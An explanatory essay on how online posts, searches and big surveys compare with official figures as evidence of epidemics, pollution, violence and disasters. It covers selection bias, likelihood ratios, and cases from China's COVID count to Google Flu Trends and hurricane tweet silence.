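China ended mass testing and most quarantines in early December 2022, and the official count soon stopped reflecting the size of the epidemic. On 23 December the head of Qingdao's health commission estimated that the city was having 490,000 to 530,000 new infections a day. The official count for that day was 31 cases for all of Shandong, the province that includes Qingdao. Both numbers came from officials, so the gap arose partly because the national count still relied on tests that most people no longer took.

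An online survey came much closer than official case counts to the true scale of infection. By 25 December, the disease control centre in Sichuan, a province of about 84 million people, had received about 158,500 replies to a questionnaire, and 64 percent of respondents reported having been infected. People who had been ill probably had more reason to reply, but even a tenth of that share would have meant more than five million infections in Sichuan. Officials were then announcing about 4,000 cases a day for the whole country.

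The gap was also large for deaths. Officials at first counted only people who died of respiratory failure caused by the virus, and announced only a few dozen deaths in the first month. On 14 January 2023 they announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals since 8 December, of which 5,503 were from respiratory failure. The narrow definition could have made the count about 11 times too low, but it can't explain why officials hadn't announced thousands of deaths that did meet it.

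In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Xiao, Unger and colleagues (2023) estimated deaths without using the official count. They started with obituaries of current and retired staff published by three universities, two in Beijing and one in Harbin. They extended the estimate to other provinces using searches for words related to death and funerals on Baidu, China's main search engine. They estimated that 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died in December and January than usual.

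The estimate is about 31 times the official hospital figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the estimate covers a longer period and includes deaths at home. It is also very uncertain, ranging from 0.71 to 4.43 million deaths, and it depends on how well three universities and a search engine represent the whole country. Even the lowest value is nearly 12 times the official figure, so the official figure would have missed most deaths at any value in the range.

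Searches have an advantage over posts as evidence of local conditions when people are afraid to speak. Other users can't see a search, so censors have less reason to block it and the person searching has less to fear. People also often look up a crematorium because they need one, whereas they may post about crematoriums after only reading about them.

### Haze and official air

China's air pollution figures provide clearer evidence of an incentive to understate, because researchers could compare readings from before and after automatic monitors made them harder to alter. Cities earned credit for "blue-sky days," when a pollution index stayed at 100 or below. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found suspiciously many days just within that limit in about half of the cities it studied. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found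 that reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately after cities switched to automatic monitors and stayed higher.

Residents can see thick haze regardless of what the monitor records. *Social Media as a Sensor of Air Quality and Public Response in China* (Wang, Paul and Dredze, 2015) compared 93 million Weibo posts with measured particle pollution in 74 cities. The volume of posts about pollution had a Pearson correlation of up to 0.72 with particle levels, which accounts for about half of the variation between cities. Posts could therefore have identified many of the dirtiest cities.

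It is less clear that anyone could have used posts to detect that a city was understating its pollution by a third. Fog looks like smog, some harmful air looks clear, and residents of a city that is always hazy may stop mentioning the haze. Some people also post about the air only after checking the official reading.

Greenstone and colleagues found evidence that residents relied on the official figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the monitors became automatic. The switch changed the published numbers but not the air, so residents had not fully worked out how bad the pollution was from what they could see outside.

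### Shootings in Mexico

Residents are much less likely to misidentify gunfire than haze. During Mexico's drug war, criminal groups threatened and killed journalists, and newspapers in several cities stopped covering much of the violence. Local officials often had their own reasons to keep quiet. *The New War Correspondents* (Monroy-Hernández, boyd and colleagues, 2013) examines Twitter use in four affected cities, including Monterrey and Reynosa, where residents used shared hashtags to warn one another which streets to avoid.

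A few users, whom the study calls curators, collected other people's reports and passed them on to large audiences. This helped drivers choose routes, but it also concentrated influence, which made some of Becker's networks unreliable. If a curator believes a false report, thousands of people may receive it within minutes.

False reports could do harm. In August 2011, rumours on Twitter and Facebook that gunmen were attacking schools in Veracruz sent parents racing across the city, and officials blamed the panic for more than 20 car accidents. The state charged two people with terrorism for spreading the rumours and released them the following month. A newspaper could have checked such a rumour with a few telephone calls, but many residents no longer expected the press to tell them about attacks.

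Criminals also attacked people who posted. In September 2011, killers in Nuevo Laredo left notes beside their victims threatening anyone who reported on them online. Like official censorship, such violence may result in fewer posts from the most dangerous places than from somewhat safer ones.

People also got used to the violence. *"Narco" Emotions* (De Choudhury, Monroy-Hernández and Mark, 2014) found that negative emotion in tweets from four cities declined between 2010 and 2012 while violence was rising. A researcher who measured danger by the tone of the tweets would have concluded that the cities were becoming safer. A report that names a street and a time is still informative even if the person writing it is no longer shocked.

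### Ebola in Congo, 2026

Residents have less of an advantage over officials when neither can recognise the danger. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first notice of the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 16 May (*Disease Outbreak News*, 2026). Genetic sequencing later showed that the virus had been circulating since mid-February (CIDRAP, *WHO: Ebola outbreak began in February, deaths near 2,000*, 2026). Early tests did not detect the Bundibugyo strain, and doctors probably mistook many cases for malaria or typhoid.

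These accounts contain no evidence of rumours, online or local, before the declaration, so the outbreak doesn't count as a case of residents knowing before officials did. People may still have been worried without any rumours being reported. Families must have noticed relatives dying, but in a region where malaria and typhoid are common, a post about a death from fever would not have looked unusual, and its writer would have had no way of knowing the cause was Ebola.

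The number of such posts might have been more informative than any single post. If deaths from fever in one town had doubled between February and April, relatives' posts could have revealed the increase even if nobody knew the cause, provided that enough residents were online and someone was counting the posts. CIDRAP reports that by August, 60 to 70 percent of deaths were happening outside treatment centres, so a health service that counted only its own patients would still have missed most of them.

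Once an outbreak has a name, posts about it become less useful as evidence. *Fighting suspicion and mistrust about Ebola* (Emanuel, 2026) describes rumours and falsehoods on social media as a big challenge for people fighting the outbreak. A count of posts containing the word "Ebola" would include these along with genuine reports of illness.

### Rumours of plague, October 2026

In October 2026, many people online believed that officials were hiding an outbreak. A 28-year-old worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, entered hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September and died on 2 October. According to Raw Story's *'Incredibly alarming'* (2026), a senior Russian official posted that she had died of plague, then edited the post to add "possibly." Doctors placed nearly 200 people under observation. Media outlets claimed that she had broken a test tube of plague bacteria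 a week before her death.

Russian authorities denied most of this. They told WHO that there had been no laboratory accident, that tests on the worker and her contacts had found no plague or other high-threat pathogen, and that none of the contacts had developed symptoms. Meduza's *Siberian governor announces 'all-clear'* (2026) reports that the regional governor said she had community-acquired pneumonia (caught outside a hospital) and announced on 8 October that precautions were over. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that outside experts were not convinced.

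Meanwhile, the rumours had reached China. An early post on X warned of possible lockdowns in three northeastern provinces. IBTimes UK's *China and Russia Held Plague Drill Weeks Before Viral Post* (2026) notes that the two countries had recently held a real drill simulating an imported plague case, which may have made the warning more believable. Yang (2026), in *肺鼠疫已經傳到中國？*, lists claims on X of three confirmed cases in Henan and of more than 70 patients, 40 of them dead, at a hospital in Erenhot, an Inner Mongolian border town. Other posts said the disease had reached Shanghai and Chongqing.

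No official source confirmed any of these plague cases, and SETN's *網爆內蒙醫院狂收70名鼠疫患40死* (2026) reports that officials in Inner Mongolia denied admitting plague patients. One account on X claimed that hospitals had orders to write "pneumonia of unknown cause" instead of "plague." If that were true, a denial would not be evidence against the rumour. How much a denial should count depends on what else supports the rumour, and here there was very little.

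The number of posts added almost no evidence for the rumour. Many of them went back to a single death in Siberia, so ten thousand posts could contain no more information than one. China also blocks X, so many of the people spreading the claims on X were probably not in China, let alone in Erenhot. Posts from many people in Erenhot describing funerals or sick relatives would have been much better evidence. A lack of such posts would have counted against the rumour but not disproved it, because censors might have deleted them from Chinese sites.

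A local health notice then made the rumour look more plausible. On 11 October the media published a plague warning from the disease control centre in Hulunbuir, a Chinese city on the Russian border. The notice was quite reassuring, as the centre rated the local risk as low and said the city had recorded no human plague since 1927, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese border city Hulunbuir issues risk alert after suspected pneumonic plague death* (2026).

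Officials soon deleted the notice. Shanghai Observer's *呼伦贝尔发布鼠疫提示后删除* (2026) reports that the city's health commission called the notice routine education and said it was removed to avoid misunderstanding. The news site found similar notices from other parts of Inner Mongolia in ordinary months, which supports this explanation. But this notice also mentioned the death in Irkutsk, so it wasn't purely routine. Deleting it was probably a mistake, because people who suspect a cover-up will treat the deletion as evidence of one.

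Investigators have confirmed the death but not its cause. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) reports no evidence of continuing spread, based on information from Russia, and WHO's list of outbreak notices had no further notice about the case by 17 November. An outbreak as large as the posts described would have been hard to hide for that long, since patients would have kept appearing in several large cities.

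### How health agencies check rumours

WHO first heard of the Irkutsk death from media reports, on the day it happened. It contacted Russian authorities the next day, according to Astro Awani's *WHO pantau rapi kematian pekerja makmal Rusia* (2026). The International Health Regulations, a treaty covering nearly every country, allow WHO to act on unofficial reports. WHO assesses the report and asks the government to verify it, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

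WHO and its partners find such reports with a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. Software collects articles from news sites, government pages and other public sources, groups duplicates, and labels each article by disease and place. Analysts then decide which ones to investigate. This method can pick up a danger that only one person has mentioned, which a count of posts cannot.

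On 31 December 2019, the system picked up a ProMED report about pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, an online bulletin about disease outbreaks, had found an internal notice from Wuhan's health authorities circulating on Chinese social media. People online had revealed what officials already knew, and this one leaked document was more useful than many posts expressing worry.

Most rumours turn out to be less serious. These three led WHO to ask a government for information.

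| Rumour or report | What the government told WHO |
|---|---|
| Clusters of pneumonia in children, northern China, November 2023 | Known infections, with nothing unusual or new |
| Patients coughing up blood, Moscow area, spring 2025 | Five cases of mycoplasma pneumonia, a familiar bacterial infection |
| Death of a plague laboratory worker, Irkutsk, October 2026 | No plague or other high-threat pathogen found, and no confirmed cause |

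Chinese officials announced a rise in respiratory illness at a press conference in November 2023, nine days before WHO asked for details, according to Fortune (2023). The Moscow story first appeared on a Telegram channel with over 1.2 million subscribers, according to the Daily Dot, and some people blamed a Ukrainian bioweapon. China Daily (2025) quotes a WHO representative as saying that laboratory tests had confirmed the ordinary explanation.

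People really were ill in all three cases, but the rumours were wrong, or went beyond the evidence, when they named a cause. Residents can see that a neighbour is coughing up blood, though only a laboratory can identify the bacterium. An agency can therefore take a report of illness seriously while ignoring the explanation that comes with it.

WHO usually has to get its information from the government that may be hiding something. WHO's statement about Irkutsk relied on tests that Russia carried out and described. The treaty lets WHO share what it knows with other countries if a government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, but WHO can't send investigators into a hospital without permission.

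National agencies can check reports more easily within their own borders. *Outbreak Verification Summary, Week 5, 2026* (2026), from Thailand's Department of Disease Control, lists the events that health workers across the country reported for verification that week, including two clusters of respiratory illness. A local health worker can visit the clinic, examine the patients and send samples to a laboratory. These checks settle most rumours faster than reading more posts would.

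## When do post counts mislead?

Fake accounts and censors can distort post counts, but counts can also mislead when people can post freely and mean what they write. People may post heavily about a danger far from them or stop mentioning one that hasn't gone away, and those in the most trouble may not post at all.

### Four cases of Ebola

By the end of October 2014, only four people in the United States had tested positive for Ebola. *Vaccination hesitancy* reports that Twitter users sent 10.5 million tweets mentioning the disease in the three weeks to 6 October alone. It also cites polls in which 68 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about a large US outbreak within a year.

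Researchers usually can't tell how many posts about a disease come from sick people and how many from people who have watched the news. In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear* (2015), Towers, Afzal and colleagues studied six weeks of US tweets and Google searches about Ebola. Virtually none came from people with the disease, so the totals measured public interest, and the researchers could estimate how much of that interest followed news coverage. They removed retweets and the accounts of obvious news organisations, then compared the daily totals with the number of Ebola videos from Fox News and MSNBC, which stood in for news coverage in general.

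Their model treats interest as an infection that news videos spread. In its simplest form,

reactions per day = β × videos that day × share of people still susceptible,

where β is the number of reactions one video would cause if everyone were susceptible. Anyone who tweets or searches stops being susceptible, so later videos get a weaker response. The researchers call this boredom, and compared the model with a straight line that leaves it out.

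| | Total in six weeks | R-squared with boredom | R-squared of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with "Ebola" | 251,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tweets with "Ebola" and "symptoms" | 2,350 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Searches for "Ebola" | 26,100,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Searches for "Ebola symptoms" | 4,240,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Searches for "Do I have Ebola" | 22,200 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Using their model, Towers and colleagues estimated that an early video prompted about 22,000 searches for "Ebola." When they reversed the model, so that tweets and searches drove the news, R-squared fell to between 0.32 and 0.41. But each new case would have prompted both television coverage and conversation, so coverage and online activity would have partly matched even if nobody had watched those two channels. It is safer to conclude that people were reacting to the news, wherever they got it.

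Counting only more specific phrases isn't enough to make counts reliable. Searches for "Do I have Ebola" were less than a thousandth as common as searches for "Ebola," but there were still more than 5,000 of them for every actual case. Leaving out reposts isn't enough either. Most of the 6.4 million tweets in *Fear on the networks* were retweets of news agencies and health organisations. But when Towers and colleagues removed retweets from their own data, the remaining tweets still followed the news.

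A researcher could also predict the news-driven part of the count and look for illness in what is left. With an R-squared of 0.75, however, the leftover daily swings are still half as large as the original ones. The model did worse when the researchers fitted it to the first half of the period and predicted the second, with an R-squared of 0.63 for tweets and 0.37 for "Do I have Ebola." A few hundred people who were actually sick would probably have been impossible to detect.

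Search interest was a poor guide to where Ebola was. Worldwide searches were 76 times higher in October 2014 than in March, when the outbreak in Guinea was first reported, according to *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour*. Searches peaked with news of the first US case. In the three worst-hit West African countries, searches spiked after the first quarantines and the declaration of an emergency, then declined. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths, nearly all in West Africa.

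Towers and colleagues warn that although most published studies of online data and epidemics report a good match, researchers often leave failures unpublished. Several members of the team had run into such difficulties in their own unpublished work with Twitter.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used searches instead of posts, but its errors are better documented than those of any post count. Starting in 2008, it estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness from how often people searched for 45 terms. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had to wait for reports from clinics.

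Google's engineers picked the search terms for Google Flu Trends from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 official data points. With that many candidates, some will match by luck or because they also peak in winter. The engineers removed obvious examples, such as searches about high school basketball, but the system still partly tracked winter instead of flu. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes how the system missed the first wave of H1N1 swine flu in spring 2009. Google then recalibrated it.

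The estimate later erred in the opposite direction and was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In early 2013 it was more than double the official figure, and it put that winter's peak three weeks late. These were the average errors over the test period, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Projection from older official figures | 0.31 |
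| Both combined | 0.23 |

Google's estimate was less accurate than a projection from old data, but it still contained information that the old data lacked.

Alarming news about a severe flu season may explain some of the overestimate that winter, but it doesn't explain why the overestimates lasted two years. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people had the flu. A social media company could similarly distort a count of posts by changing which posts it recommends.

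Google ended Flu Trends in August 2015. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that critics were too harsh because they compared its estimates with final official figures. Only provisional figures were available at the time, since some clinics report late. Google's mean squared error was 33 times that of the provisional figures in the 2012–13 season and about 2.5 times outside it. The 2.5 ratio is bad but not absurd for an estimate that arrived earlier.

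Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a model that used the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. The correction lowered the squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, though the remaining fifth that season would still have been several times the error in the provisional figures. But adding the corrected estimates to official data improved forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in every season and in all but two regions.

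*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested a similar fix, a model that continually updated its estimate of how searches relate to flu. The model's average error was 16 to 53 percent lower than that of a model using only past flu levels. In *Twitter*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who were among the best-known critics of Google Flu Trends, also stress that its problems are not inherent to big data.

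These corrections depend on regular official data. Official flu figures come out every week, so researchers can soon see when a model's estimates are too high. They have almost no data for recalibrating a model in a town that floods once in ten years, and none at first for a new disease.

### Getting used to danger

People may react differently when the same conditions recur, even if the news and the platform stay the same. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), a study of tweets about the weather, found that people judge whether a temperature is unusual by the weather of recent years, not by the longer historical record. Repeated unusual temperatures became unremarkable within about two to eight years.

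A post count calibrated in one year can fail in another if people's posting habits change. In a hypothetical city, 2 percent of users post about the heat in a week when hospitals admit 100 people with heat-related illness. A researcher concludes that each percentage point of users represents 50 admissions. Several hot summers later, people are half as likely to post about the same conditions, so the researcher would estimate 50 admissions in a week that had 100.

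| | Actual admissions | Users who post | Estimated admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heatwave | 100 | 2% | 100 |
| Same conditions, years later | 100 | 1% | 50 |
| Worse conditions, years later | 150 | 1.5% | 75 |

In the last row, admissions have risen by half since the first heatwave, but the estimate has fallen by a quarter.

Comparing cities in the same week avoids the problem only if they have had similar weather in recent years. Otherwise the city where heat is new will have more posts than an equally hot city that is used to it. The difference can reflect real danger, because people unused to heat may be less prepared for it, but a count can't show how much is due to danger and how much to surprise.

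Extreme temperatures continued to make people's tweets more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so tone was a more reliable signal than the number of weather tweets. "They stop talking about it," Moore told Kerlin in *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, but that doesn't mean the weather has stopped making them worse off.

The tone of posts tracked conditions less closely in the pandemic. Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, analysed about 20 million tweets from 12 countries between March and June 2020. They measured how often people used words associated with anger, anxiety, death and other subjects. Emotional words were most common in mid-to-late March and then declined, while words about death became more common. On average, people used less emotional language on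 days with more cases and deaths.

Dyer and Kolic interpret this as psychophysical numbing, in which people become more indifferent to suffering as the number of victims grows. Fading novelty could also explain much of it. In Britain and Spain, daily deaths peaked in April and then fell, but emotional language did not return to its March level. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who used emotional words to track the danger would have thought it greatest in March, before deaths peaked in those countries.

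Dyer and Kolic also tested how attention to death grew with the number of deaths. Two formulas from research on how people perceive light, sound and other stimuli fitted well:

attention = a + b × log(deaths), or attention = c × deaths^β.

If attention grows with the logarithm of deaths, going from 100 daily deaths to 1,000 adds only as much attention as going from 10 to 100. If attention is instead proportional to deaths raised to a power β that is less than one, it also grows more slowly than deaths. In an earlier study of how people respond to war deaths, β was 0.32, so ten times as many deaths get only about 2.1 times as much attention.

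If β were known, a researcher could reverse the formula and estimate deaths from attention, but small errors in measuring attention would cause much larger errors in the estimate. Deaths would be proportional to attention raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.32, or about 3.1. Measuring attention 10 percent too high would therefore make the estimate of deaths 35 percent too high, and measuring it 20 percent too high would make the estimate 77 percent too high.

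The formulas alone would put places in the right order, because in them more deaths always mean more attention. But Dyer and Kolic found that sensitivity to deaths varied between countries, so a more sensitive country could show more attention with fewer deaths. Other events can also interfere. In the United States, words about death peaked again at the end of May 2020, when the murder of George Floyd led to nationwide protests, even though the researchers had collected only tweets that mentioned the virus.

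### When the people who answer are different

Selection bias is error that arises when the people in the data differ from those missing from it in ways related to what is being measured. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error it causes in an average.

Let R be 1 for each person whose answer is in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the person's answer. The average of R is f, the share of the population recorded. The average answer in the data is the average of R × G divided by f, so

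error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) ÷ f.

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Calling the standard deviation of the answers σ and dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any set of people whose recorded answers are true. In a properly random sample, ρ is zero on average because people's answers don't affect whether they are included.

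Suppose 100,000 of a city's million residents say whether their home has flooded, and the correlation ρ between responding and having a flooded home is 0.05. The fraction who respond, f, is 0.1, so the error in the estimated flooding rate is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ = 0.05 × 3 × σ = 0.15σ, where σ is the standard deviation of flooding across residents. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n, which equals (0.15σ)² when n is about 44. The 100,000 responses are therefore only as accurate as a random sample of about 44 people.

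A correlation of 0.05 between being flooded and responding is easy to miss. If half the homes have flooded, that correlation means 11.5 percent of flooded residents respond and 8.5 percent of the others do. The estimated share of flooded homes would then be 57.5 percent instead of 50 percent. With 100,000 responses, the usual margin of error is only 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate would look very precise.

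More responses would not help if the two groups kept responding in the same proportion. With response rates of 1.15 and 0.85 percent, the result would still be 57.5 percent. Averaging does not remove this kind of bias in any crowd, so more data only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Size does help once the data include nearly everyone, as *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out. If 99 percent of the residents had responded, a correlation of 0.05 would have caused an error of only 0.25 percentage points. Posts about a disaster never come from close to that share of the population.

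Meng estimated that the correlation (ρ) between supporting Donald Trump and responding to a large survey before the 2016 US election was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In an evenly split race, response rates of 9.5 per thousand among Trump voters and 10.5 per thousand among everyone else would be enough to produce it.

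### Huge surveys, wrong answers

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a good test of the formula because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of US adults with the CDC's count of people who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
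|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of 10 people would have. The CDC's count could also be wrong, but an error of 5 or 10 percent would not change the main finding. The smallest survey did best because its organisers recruited people by post and gave internet access to those who lacked it. Small size alone did not make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC figure.

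*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys in India, one with about 25,000 responses and a more carefully designed one with about 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, but the larger survey was less accurate.

A survey whose figures are much too high can still rank places fairly well, but this isn't guaranteed. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states had a Kendall correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, so it put about one in three pairs of states in the wrong order. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the survey's national figure had become less accurate. Perhaps the real differences between states had grown large enough to outweigh the bias.

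*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. Meng's correlation, when calculated from the total error, also includes errors unrelated to who responds, such as people misunderstanding a question. The reply also argues that the correlation can't show whether a survey is good for following trends. That is true in general, but these surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, as their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May.

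The usual fix is weighting, which counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. It would have helped the Facebook survey, which had too few people without a college degree and did not weight by education. But the Census survey did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high. Weighting depends on the people who respond being like the people in their group who don't. A graduate who answers a health survey may be more likely to be vaccinated than one who ignores it, and giving graduates less weight doesn't correct that.

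Post counts can mislead even when a researcher gives extra weight to older users to make up for how few of them are on the platform. An 80-year-old who posts during a storm has a working phone and knows how to use the app, and may be in much less danger than one who doesn't post.

### Why a count needs the correlation that spoils a survey

Meng's formula applies directly when researchers average what people report, such as the depth of water in their street. It applies differently when they count how many people post. In the example of the two towns, a share w of users were witnesses, who posted at rate p, while others posted at rate q. The covariance between witnessing and posting is then

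w × (1 − w) × (p − q).

If witnesses and other users are equally likely to post (p = q), the covariance is zero and the people posting are a representative sample of all users. This is ideal for a survey but makes a count useless, because a count depends on witnesses posting more than other people do. The gap between p and q also has to be similar from place to place, which is unlikely if income, age or surroundings affect how much people post.

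### Who posts, and who falls silent

People tweet far more in some places than in others, even on ordinary days. In *Mind the Gaps*, Samuels (2020) studied cities on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts and found nearly five times as many tweets per resident in Houston, Texas, as in Biloxi, Mississippi. Many parts of Biloxi produced fewer than ten tweets in eight hours.

Dividing posts by the number of active users corrects for ordinary differences in how many people use the platform, but not for differences that appear only in a disaster. Samuels examined these in Houston during Hurricane Harvey, using 13 measures of vulnerability, including poverty, unemployment, disability, lack of a car, and the shares of residents under 17 and over 65. In places with more vulnerable residents, tweeting fell during the hurricane in a way that could not have been predicted from ordinary days.

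Suppose two districts each have 1,000 active users, and a flood damages the homes of 200 users in each. If 10 percent of the victims post once in the richer district and 4 percent do in the poorer one, the counts will be 20 and 8. The richer district will look much worse hit, and neither district's past posts would reveal the mistake.

Poorer residents might stop posting in a storm. Samuels notes that many rely on internet access in places such as cafés, which may close, and that badly maintained infrastructure may fail first. Samuels also cites a study of Hurricane Sandy that found that half of the deaths in New York occurred in an area with relatively few tweets. An agency that sent help wherever people were posting most would have neglected that area.

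### A fall in posts as a sign of damage

If damage can stop people from posting, a sudden fall in posts might show where the damage is. Samuels, Taylor and Mohammadi (2020) tested this in *Silence of the Tweets* with 1.1 million tweets from nine cities hit by Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate in 2017. They divided the land into hexagons of 10 square kilometres and used the surge formula to measure how far the number of tweets in each hexagon deviated from its level over the previous six weeks or so.

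They ranked the hexagons by raw deviation, with the largest falls at the bottom and the largest rises at the top, and by absolute deviation, which ranks a large fall as high as an equally large rise. They then compared both rankings with the worst damage that FEMA had recorded to any building in each hexagon. The table gives Spearman's correlations for the day of greatest damage. An asterisk marks a correlation so strong that it would rarely occur by chance.

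| City or area | Absolute deviation | Raw deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.12* | 0.08* |
| Beaumont | 0.25* | −0.07 |
| Florida Keys | 0.32* | −0.31* |
| Miami | 0.10* | −0.12* |
| Fort Myers | 0.15* | −0.14* |
| Tampa | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Jacksonville | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Biloxi | 0.18* | −0.17* |
| Mobile | 0.16* | −0.08 |

Samuels and colleagues conclude that damage is more strongly related to changes in the number of posts in both directions than to increases alone. In the Keys, Miami, Fort Myers and Biloxi, tweets tended to fall most where the damage was worst (the negative numbers in the right-hand column), so a ranking by increases would have sent help to the wrong places. Ranking by the size of the fall would have worked about as well there as ranking by absolute deviation, but with absolute deviation nobody has to know in advance whether damage will raise or lower the number of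 posts.

The correlations are weak, and some appeared too early for damage to have caused them. The day before landfall, the correlation for the absolute deviation was already 0.39 in the Keys and 0.20 in Mobile, higher than on the day of landfall. People were probably leaving the places where they expected the worst damage. More than six million people evacuated for Irma.

Falls in tweets could also match damage ratings because busy hexagons have more buildings, even if the damage stopped nobody from tweeting. Tweets can fall far below normal in a busy hexagon, but hardly at all in one that usually has none or one a day. With more buildings, a busy hexagon is also more likely to have at least one destroyed, and so to have a higher damage rating.

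The evidence of real silence is better in Beaumont, Texas. Neither Beaumont nor Houston had a comprehensive evacuation order, and a mobile phone study found only about 5 percent fewer people on the Texas coast. Beaumont's correlation was zero the day before landfall and the day of landfall, then rose to 0.25 on the day of the worst damage. That timing is what one would expect if damage was disrupting people's posts, but it was the only day of the eight with a clear match.

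A city's total can hide a drop in posts across most of its area. Houston's tweets peaked on 26 and 27 August, the same two days when the largest number of hexagons had fewer tweets than normal. A few areas were tweeting so much that the total rose while most of the city became quieter. The same effect may also have contributed to the poor match between posts and damage on the day Sandy made landfall.

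Silence is informative only where people usually post. If an average of five people in a neighbourhood post each day, independently of one another, nobody will post on about 0.7 percent of ordinary days. A system monitoring 1,000 such neighbourhoods for silence would raise about seven false alarms a day. If the average is only two people, nobody will post on about 14 percent of days, and silence means very little. Emergency managers could compare quiet neighbourhoods with maps of power cuts and evacuation orders, then call or visit those whose silence neither explains.

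The method failed for Hurricane Maria, the worst disaster the researchers tried to include. After the hurricane destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power and communications in September 2017, an unusually high share of the tweets labelled as coming from the island appeared to have false locations. Counting these tweets would have given the impression that people on the island were still posting. Samuels and colleagues had to leave Puerto Rico out of the analysis.

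### When a government blocks the platform

A government can also cut off posts from a whole country at once. Two earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria on 6 February 2023, and thousands of eyewitnesses posted pictures and videos, mostly on Twitter. On 8 February, while rescuers were still searching for survivors, internet providers in Turkey blocked the site for about 12 hours. Susarla (2023), in *Twitter cut off in Turkey amid earthquake rescue operations*, writes that the government was probably responsible for the block, which appeared to hamper the rescue.

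Some people could still reach Twitter with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites a user visits from the internet provider. The remaining posts would have come disproportionately from people who already had a VPN or could install one, and someone trapped with a dying phone battery was unlikely to be among them. Twitter also had a worldwide fault that day, so people could not have identified the cause of the drop in posts from its timing.

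Earthquake damage stops posts from some streets but not others, whereas a national block on a platform also affects cities the earthquake never touched. A researcher who saw posts from the disaster area collapse could have checked İzmir, hundreds of kilometres away on the Aegean coast. If posts had collapsed there too, the fall would have been a poor guide to which towns needed rescuers.

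## How should someone weigh an online signal against an official figure?

Suppose posts about flooding increase sharply in a town, but the authorities announce that there is no danger. Residents have to decide what to do before anyone can establish whether the town is in danger. They should weigh the posts and the announcement by asking how often each would appear if the town were in danger, and how often if it were safe.

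### The likelihood ratio

A surge of local posts is evidence of danger only if surges are more common in endangered towns than in safe ones. If posts surge in 80 percent of endangered towns and 10 percent of safe towns, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. The chance that a town is in danger also depends on the prior, which is the chance of danger before anyone looks at the posts.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 towns are in danger one night, and posts surge in 16 of them and in 98 of the 980 safe towns. Only 16 of the 114 towns with a surge, or about 14 percent, are in danger. If a storm has put 200 of the towns in danger and posts surge at the same rates, there are surges in 160 endangered towns and 80 safe ones, so a town with a surge has a 67 percent chance of being in danger.

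The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2, or two to one, which is 67 percent.

Suppose officials give an all-clear in 95 percent of safe towns and 30 percent of endangered ones, perhaps because some floods rise between their gauges. The all-clear has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 95, or about 0.32. It cuts the odds of danger from 2 to 0.63, and the probability from 67 to 39 percent.

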